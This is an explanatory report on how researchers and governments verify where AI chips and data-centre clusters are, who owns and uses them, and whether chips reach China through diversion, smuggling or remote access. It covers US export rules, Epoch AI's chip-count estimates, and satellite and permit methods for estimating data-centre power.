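# Verifying where large AI computing clusters are and what they are used for, including chips diverted through grey markets

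## What has to be verified, and why it is difficult

AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of the most powerful ones to China. Governments, researchers and companies have since tried to establish where such chips go after sale, who controls them and what they compute, which is usually called verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) defines the word more narrowly for export control, as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. Much of the same work is also useful to people with no stake in export law, such as an investor who doubts a company's claim about the size of its data centre.

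### Location, owner, user and use

Verifiers need to establish where a chip is, who owns it, who uses it and what it runs. Avellar and Grunewald sort the available checks into end-location, end-user and end-use verification. Their end-user category covers both the buyer of a chip and anyone who gains access to its computing power. Verifiers need to distinguish the buyer from the user because cloud providers own chips and rent them out over a network, often to customers in other countries.

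Suppose a Singaporean company buys 2,000 H100s, installs them in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to a software firm in Shanghai, which uses them to train a language model. The chips, their owner and their user are then in three different countries. The Shanghai firm knows what the chips are running, but the Singaporean company may have only a rough idea.

For years US law treated buying chips and renting them very differently. If the Shanghai firm had bought the chips itself, through a Malaysian subsidiary, the seller would have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that requirement for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever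 it takes delivery. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese firms therefore rented restricted chips in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes.

Even when chips are where they are supposed to be, their use may be a concern. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An inspector who found all 2,000 chips in Malaysia, with every serial number in order, would have confirmed their location but not whether a company in Shanghai was using them to train AI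 models.

### Chips, clusters and power

A server is a single computer, and an H100 server typically holds eight chips. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and Nvidia now sells racks of 72 chips as single systems. A cluster is a large number of chips networked to work on the same task, for example 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the machines and supplies them with power and cooling. It can hold several clusters with different owners.

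Chips differ so much in power that a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, while the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules, counts as about 0.15. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts China's legal H20 imports before April 2025 at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100e. At 0.15 each, that is nearly 1.5 million chips. However, H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out how fast a chip moves data to and from memory or to other chips, the properties for which the US government restricted the H20 in 2025.

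Electricity use is another measure of a cluster's size, and it leaves traces outside the building. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overheads. An eight-chip H100 server needs about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 1,250 servers above need 12.5 megawatts. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity, so if the whole site has 15 megawatts, its peak PUE is 15 ÷ 12.5 = 1.2. An outside analyst works backwards from the site's 15 megawatts to 12.5 megawatts of IT power and then to 10,000 H100s. The last step holds only if the chips are H100s, because fewer, more powerful chips could draw the same power.

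### Who wants to know

BIS needs all four facts, because a licence can depend on any of them. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons of mass destruction, military planning and autonomous military systems, and for surveillance of its own citizens. Countries that host data centres also have reason to check, since they risk US restrictions if chips are diverted through their territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

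Researchers want to know how much computing power each country has, and smuggled chips could change the answer substantially. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they account for about a third of China's total.

Investors need to know how secure a chipmaker's revenue is. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported that Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and that its outlook for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. If some of the chips Nvidia sells elsewhere end up in China, stricter enforcement would reduce sales that appear unconnected to China.

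States that might one day sign an agreement on AI are another audience for verification. Avellar and Grunewald argue that such an agreement would need credible monitoring, and that export control offers a chance to test the methods beforehand. They add that diverted chips would weaken the agreement from the start, because nobody can easily track or reclaim them. Unlike a party to a treaty, which would have accepted inspection in advance, China has accepted no such inspection under US export law.

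### US controls from October 2022 to January 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS added certain advanced chips, and computers that contain them, to its control list. It also began to require licences for items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The chip controls took effect two weeks later.

The 2022 controls covered a chip only if both its performance and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set thresholds, so Nvidia could keep selling chips by slowing the links. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. The controls now covered any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is computing power relative to chip area. In the same package, BIS introduced the worldwide licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies and extended the chip controls to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau.

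The H20 passed the 2023 test, but on 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence for China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed both messages to investors, along with the official reason, the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the company expected charges of $5.5 billion.

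Washington reversed its policy three months later. Fortune (2025) reported on 15 July that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had announced the US government's approval for H20 sales. The sales still required licences, and Nvidia itself said more cautiously that it was filing applications and that the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

A larger concession followed for the H200, a chip with the H100's peak arithmetic and faster memory. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January. Applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)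 contains the conditions:

- The chip's "total processing performance" must be under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and H200 come to about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 1.3 H100e and the B200 is far above it.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States.
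- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Licence applications to re-export an H200 from Malaysia to China, or to sell one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial. So nobody can tell from a chip's model alone whether it reached its present owner lawfully.

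BIS has since gone further, announcing a rule on remote access on 15 November (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule has required licences since 19 November for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also requires them for most chip exports to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

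### China's limits on buying US chips

US permission to export chips to China does not mean that China will let them in. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington relented on the chip in July 2025. In January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that China was rejecting the H200 as well. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a broad Chinese policy of discouraging and restricting purchases of US chips to build up domestic suppliers, above all Huawei. According to the same article, Chinese authorities made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and often ignore grey-market imports.

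These accounts are second-hand, and the scope of the Chinese limits is less certain than that of the American ones. The Chinese limits still matter for counting chips, because a US licence is poor evidence that a shipment took place, and a Chinese buyer may have reason to hide a purchase from its own government as well as from the US government.

### Diversion, smuggling, the grey market and remote access

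Diversion means moving controlled chips to a place, user or use other than the authorised one. It does not have to involve China or cross a border. For example, a Malaysian company that passes licensed servers to an unlicensed neighbour has diverted them. Smuggling is narrower and means physically moving chips into a country in breach of export controls.

The grey market is resale outside the maker's authorised channels. Getting a controlled chip into China without a licence breaks US law, but selling it there is not illegal under Chinese law, as Epoch AI points out. Sellers in China can therefore look for customers fairly openly, and journalists have found them.

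Remote access does not require moving any chips. The Shanghai firm in the example above did not divert or smuggle any chips, and before November 2026 its arrangement was generally lawful, subject to limits on military uses and on listed organisations.

Confusing these terms leads to miscounts. Epoch AI treats every successfully smuggled chip as both diverted and resold, so adding a count of diverted chips to a count of resold ones would count many chips twice. Some diverted chips may never have reached China. An estimate of smuggling also leaves out rented computing power, which counts toward what Chinese companies can use but not toward what is inside China.

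### Where the records run out

A chip can pass through several companies before anyone uses it. Some customers buy from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and others from resellers who get their stock from distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, but the resellers are many small firms around the world, and tracing every chip's full paper trail would not be feasible.

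Legal responsibility weakens along the same chain. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must inquire if there are warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller remains liable under US law, but American investigators may need another government's help to examine its records.

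Licence applications and export filings show BIS how many chips a customer has received over time, but most buyers have no duty to report what is on site today. The exception is a class of pre-approved data centres, the Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. To check other sites, BIS would have to send staff, and it has few. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short. They conclude that private companies will have to do much of the checking.

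Inspectors also need the host country's consent. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS puts a foreign company on a public list of unverified parties if the company's government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request. A further 60-day process can then move the company to the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. About four months can pass between the request and the heavier sanction, which is ample time to remove the servers from a data centre.

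## Counting the chips sold and assigning them to owners and countries

No government or company publishes a register of the world's AI chips. The nearest public substitute is a group of datasets from Epoch AI, which start with chipmakers' revenue and work down to chips, owners and countries. Listed companies must report revenue every quarter, but few of them say how many chips they sold. For each chip model, the calculation is:

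chips sold = revenue from that model ÷ average price per chip

Multiplying the result by the model's H100e value gives its computing power.

### From revenue to computing power

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips and the best documented. It divides its data-centre revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly chips and servers. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the following nine months. Epoch AI assumes 95–99% of this is hardware revenue and divides it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors. Nvidia said, for example, that its Blackwell generation, mainly the B200 and B300, made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI takes chip prices from press reports and analysts.

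Nvidia's sales of the H20 in spring 2025 make a convenient example. They came to $4.6 billion, and Epoch AI puts the chip's price that year at $10,000 to $13,000, with a central value of about $11,400:

$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips

404,000 × 0.15 ≈ 60,000 H100e

If the true price was $10,000, Nvidia sold 460,000 chips, or 69,000 H100e. If it was $13,000, the figures fall to 354,000 chips and 53,000 H100e. An error in the price therefore changes both figures by the same proportion.

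A mistake about the chip mix causes a larger error. If an analyst assumed that the $4.6 billion came from H100s and H200s, at Epoch AI's central 2025 price of $25,600 each, the estimate would be 180,000 chips and 180,000 H100e. That is fewer than half as many chips as before, but three times the computing power. A revision to the estimates for Google's TPUs had a similar but smaller effect. The change log in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) records that in January 2026, on experts' advice, the team assumed a faster switch to newer TPU models. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their computing power by 36%.

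Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided one direct check on Epoch AI's model when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his 6 million Blackwells are 3 million chips as usually counted. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. At about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, its total would be about 850,000 H100e too low.

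The agreement on Hoppers is also weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 You and colleagues fixed a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia had disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to its earlier level.

### Google, Amazon and the Chinese chipmakers

In the years covered by the count, Google kept its TPUs and rented some of them out, so there are no TPU sales to look up. Epoch AI uses the accounts of Broadcom, which helps design the chips, has them manufactured and sells them to Google. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom chips were roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google's part was probably about $12 billion. The price per chip is an estimate built up from the cost of the parts:

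price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,900.

Such reasoning can lead to large errors. Amazon had published no total for Trainium2, its main AI chip, when You and colleagues first estimated it. They believed two data-centre campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million of the chips. They guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The difference of 1.1 million chips equals about 730,000 H100e.

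For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, whose estimates of 2025 Ascend chip output range from 200,000 (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000, which is too high to be consistent with the Commerce Department's estimate. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is easier to count because it publishes its unit sales in its annual report. After removing some cheap chips for small devices, Epoch AI counts about 110,000 AI chips for 2025, each equivalent to roughly 0.26 H100e.

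### The total so far

Epoch AI estimates that the designers it follows had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year. The estimate excludes Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras, which Epoch AI thinks together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It does not subtract scrapped chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters span a factor of about two.

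The end-of-2025 total is already well out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in 2026 would come to at least 25 million H100e, more than in all earlier years combined. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, or half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025.

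### A cross-check from components

AI chips need three components that very few companies can make, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the supply of each:

- Advanced logic wafers are the silicon discs that become processors. TSMC of Taiwan makes them.
- High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.
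- Advanced packaging joins the two. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Epoch AI tests its sales count by calculating how many wafers and how much packaging and memory the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would have required, then comparing the totals with estimates of world supply. It divides the number of chips by the number of good processors per wafer, does the same for packaging, and multiplies the number of chips by the memory in each. It then adds the components in unsold and unfinished chips, and shifts demand back by 12 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for memory and packaging, because factories use components before the chips are sold. If the four companies would have needed more packaging than TSMC produced, the sales count must be too high, or one of the conversion figures is wrong.

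The count for 2025 is consistent with the supply of packaging and memory. Epoch AI puts the probability that the four companies' estimated demand exceeded supply at about zero for packaging and about 5% for memory. Packaging supply also limits how many chips the count could have missed. By late 2025 the four companies were using 80–85% of TSMC's packaging, so even using all of it would have let them make at most a quarter more chips of the same types. The supply of logic wafers is much less useful for setting this limit, because the four companies used only about 11% of it and makers of phones and PCs compete for the rest.

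Packaging data would have helped estimate Trainium2 production. In early 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, or up to 1.4 million if Amazon delayed its next chip. You et al. knew of the forecast but thought it looked too low, though Amazon's later disclosure fits it well.

The leftover supply can also be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of high-bandwidth memory did not go to any of the four companies, which matches reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling it ahead of new US controls.

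### From sales to owners

Custom chips are easy to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon and all Huawei chips to China. It also assigns the Nvidia models designed for the Chinese market to China. Other Nvidia chips are harder to assign because Nvidia seldom names its customers.

Nvidia discloses what share of its revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, and analysts have estimated each customer's share. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft, and between 5% and 10% each to Meta, Amazon and Google. Nvidia's filings lend some support to the Microsoft figure. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* points out that Nvidia has to disclose any customer above 10% of revenue, and that its report for fiscal 2024 mentioned an unnamed indirect customer at about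 19%. Epoch AI compares these shares with each company's capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because an 11% share would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller fraction of its fast-growing budget on Nvidia.

Some of this depends on how one reads Nvidia's wording. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. For the quarter to January 2026, it said "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over half, and its finance chief said this meant the top five customers. Epoch AI takes the earlier phrase to exclude Meta, which rents out no computing power. That reading implies that the five largest buyers' share fell at the end of the year, whereas their share hardly changed if the earlier phrase included Meta.

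Despite these uncertainties, ownership is clearly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

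### What "Other" hides

Subtracting the hyperscalers and the Chinese companies leaves about 24% of the total, or almost 5 million H100e. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has some of that. Nearly all the rest is in the category "Other", which is what remains after Epoch AI has assigned the chips it can.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the "Other" category. Its most important members are probably neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, runs 850 megawatts of data centres, and there are dozens of others. The category also includes businesses that buy chips for their own use, scientific laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments that foreign governments support. Those projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though private companies appear to own most of them. The lack of detail is a problem for export control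 because a small Malaysian cloud company that rents servers to Chinese customers is in the same category as a US national laboratory.

Errors elsewhere in the count also distort a remainder such as "Other". On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) announced that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so many of them were counted under both Oracle and "Other". This added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. The correction brought the ownership figures back into line with the separate count of chips sold. Comparing the two is the best protection against such errors.

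Double counting on that scale distorts each owner's share. The five hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e is 71% of a 20 million total but only 68% of 21 million. This may be why an Epoch AI newsletter put their share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60%, while the current figures show 71%, up from 63%.

On 30 April, Epoch AI added a separate estimate for chips smuggled into China. The official buyers of these chips were outside China, so most of the chips had presumably been counted under "Other" too.

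### From sales to countries

An owner's nationality does not reveal where its chips are, since US hyperscalers build data centres all over the world. For location, Epoch AI turned to customs records. In principle the sum is simple:

chips that stay in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

The most detailed customs codes that all countries share have six digits, and none of them is specific to AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, by OEC BotMarket (2026), uses the code for processors and controllers, 8542.31, as a stand-in and finds world imports of $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's compute revenue over almost the same 12 months was $38.9 billion, about an eighth of that. Most of the $304 billion was for other processors, such as those in PCs.

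A chip's customs code can also change as it travels, first as a bare processor, then on a circuit board and finally inside a server. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) identifies a ten-digit code for graphics processors, but not every country reports trade in that much detail, so the analysis uses a six-digit code, 8473.30, that also covers related products. Customs data mostly record value, so a rise may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

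Exports matter because many servers pass through one country on their way to another, so adding up every country's imports would count them twice. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose by 146% in the year to June 2026, led by servers, according to S&P Global (2026). Few of those servers may stay in Mexico. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that Mexico supplied 34.5% of US server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan with 36%.

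Subtracting exports solves that problem but magnifies errors. Suppose a country imports $30 billion of servers and exports $28 billion, so $2 billion stays. If its records understate exports by 5%, $3.4 billion appears to stay, which is 70% too high. Customs data are therefore least reliable for transit countries, where diversion is also most likely. The importer's and exporter's records of the same trade may also differ. Epoch AI found that China has recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia has recorded as exports.

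With those reservations, Epoch AI reported on 27 October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American figure is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, because hyperscalers own many chips abroad and other companies own many in the United States.

The two figures for China, 5% by ownership and 10% by location, are further apart. Part of the gap may come from smuggled chips, which the 5% excludes. Chinese customs records may include some of these chips even when the exporter declared nothing. The figures also cover different periods, since the ownership figure stops at the end of 2025.

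### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, so the chips they use are counted under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) adds that much of Google's computing power is unavailable to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products.

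Some of the chips counted are not yet in use. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Assembly takes time, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. The count also does not show which building each chip went to, and researchers have so far matched only a minority of the world's AI computing power to known data centres.

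In the autumn of 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of chip use. Developers rarely disclose how much capacity they rent, so Epoch infers much of it from their spending and the power capacity of data centres. The estimates cover only five American developers so far. They leave out the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, as do the 5% and 10% figures.

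## Finding a data centre and measuring it from outside

Sales figures can show that a company owns 100,000 chips, but not where it put them. To find the buildings, researchers combine satellite images with permits, news reports and company statements. Epoch AI does this and publishes its data and method. Its database opened with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) and now tracks 99, many of them in the American Midwest and South.

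### From a rumour to an address

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as the usual leads for finding a data centre. A lead may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the team searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there had the same design as an Amazon data centre the team already knew in Indiana.

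Companies reuse designs, which makes this kind of matching possible. Google's first two buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, have seven cooling towers each, and Epoch AI found seven per building at another Google site. A search for one data centre can also reveal others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, the team found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

If the images are inconclusive, a permit may give the exact address, though the permit is often under an unfamiliar name. The air permits for Google's Omaha site are in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC. 3 News Now used city documents to connect that company to Google in *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*.

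Permits can also appear before any publicity. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, applied to build a 360-megawatt power plant there five months before Stargate became public, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Satellite images show that land clearing began even earlier, at the end of May 2024, although cleared land doesn't show what a developer intends to build.

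### Cooling units, generators and a substation

From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, with a large, pale, flat roof. Epoch AI looks for three features that rarely occur together elsewhere: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide to recognising them:

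- Cooling towers are rectangular blocks with large round fan openings, several feet across. Air-cooled chillers look more like shipping containers, with a grid of smaller fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are narrow boxes without fans, in regular rows along the walls. Gas turbines that supply the main power are larger and have round exhaust stacks.
- An American substation is usually an open grey lot with steel frames, transformers and cables. In the United Arab Emirates and China it may be inside a building.

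A large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. None of these signs is conclusive, because a substation next to a data centre may serve someone else, and some data centres get their power from distant plants. According to the guide, imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres without a lead.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from the number and diameter of its fans and the space it occupies, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

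IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also removes. Total cooling capacity should therefore fall between IT power and facility power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI sets peak PUE at 1.2 for hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 for all others.

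Omaha is its main published test of the cooling model. The methodology describes a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. It compares this with a permit that states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons a minute make one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts:

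144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit figure is for two buildings. *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008*, from the state's environmental regulator (NDEE), lists 14 towers with 28 cells, each with a flow of 5,160 gallons a minute. The figures agree only if the model's 210.5 megawatts also covers 14 towers. If it covers seven, the model's estimate is too high by a factor of two.

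The first reading is much more likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at 79 megawatts of IT power, which fits 105 megawatts of cooling far better than 210. Even 105 megawatts is a third more than the IT power, while a peak PUE of 1.2 allows only a fifth more. One spare tower in each building would explain the excess, since the other six could remove 90 megawatts, or 1.14 times the IT power.

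The fact sheet also allows a rough check that doesn't depend on cooling. It lists 81 large diesel generators for the two buildings, which together can burn fuel at a rate of about 590 megawatts. Diesel generators turn about 35–40% of that into electricity, or 205 to 235 megawatts. The two buildings would need 190 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.2, so the generators could carry the full load.

Floor area is a cruder guide to power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used machine learning to estimate missing power capacities from building size and climate. It cites a Goldman Sachs figure of 1,743 watts per square metre for today's data centres. AI buildings can use much more power per square metre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) assume that a 10-megawatt AI facility fits into about 2,000 square metres, which is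 5,000 watts per square metre. Using the Goldman Sachs figure would underestimate such a building's power by almost two-thirds.

### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips follows from IT power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside each server. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI accounts for it by multiplying server power by 1.14. The servers for the 10,000 H100s draw 12.5 megawatts, so the total IT power is about 14.25 megawatts.

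Suppose a hyperscaler's site has a total power capacity of 100 megawatts. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 83.3 megawatts is left for IT equipment. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200, in its 72-chip rack, at about 1,200 watts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the server overhead factor is 10,000 ÷ (8 × 700), or 1.79. For the B200 rack, Epoch AI combines both overheads into a factor of 1.74.

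| | If the chips are H100s | If the chips are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one chip | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Combined overheads | 1.79 × 1.14 = 2.04 | 1.74 |
| IT power per chip | 1.43 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Number of chips | 58,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 58,000 | 100,000 |

With a peak PUE of 1.4, all the chip counts and H100e figures would be a seventh lower. The rack's power rating makes less difference. Lockwood, describing Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, gives 140 kilowatts for a 72-chip rack, which would reduce the number of B200s to about 37,600.

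The type of chip matters far more, and nobody can see it from outside. Epoch AI usually infers it from its estimates of which chips each company bought, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. At Google's Omaha site, for example, Epoch AI assigns 79 megawatts of IT power to each of five buildings, two of which Google has yet to build. It estimates the building from 2024 at 40,000 H100e and the one it expects in 2028 at about 400,000, purely because Google's chips are improving.

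Some of the ownership estimates are based on data centres. Epoch AI estimated xAI's chip holdings from xAI's buildings, and partly did the same for Amazon. It avoids using these estimates to work out what those buildings contain, because that would be circular.

Even a disclosed chip count can be misread. A "GB200" is strictly a module with two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 B200s. A building's power capacity can show which count is right. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at OpenAI's Abilene site has about 50,000 GB200s. If these are single chips, they need around 104 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the building 103 megawatts of IT power. Twice as many chips would need far more power than the building has. Nvidia's data sheets can lead to another factor-of-two error, since they usually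 quote a peak speed that applies only when a chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. Epoch AI halves that figure.

### How accurate the estimates are

Abilene also shows how closely different kinds of evidence agree. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some come from company reports and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts. Dividing that by the 103 megawatts of IT power gives a peak PUE of 1.43.

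In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, had been handed over to its customer. That is exactly 103 megawatts per building, but the 103 figure originally came from Crusoe, so Oracle's statement shows that the companies' figures are consistent and does little to test the cooling model.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value is probably between 71 and 140 megawatts. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another figure, such as a chip count, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons are partly circular, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data after finding larger errors. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere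 from half to twice the model's result, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

A guide from the Federation of American Scientists examines xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates of its capacity range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure is 300. The guide's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this is not an independent test of those estimates.

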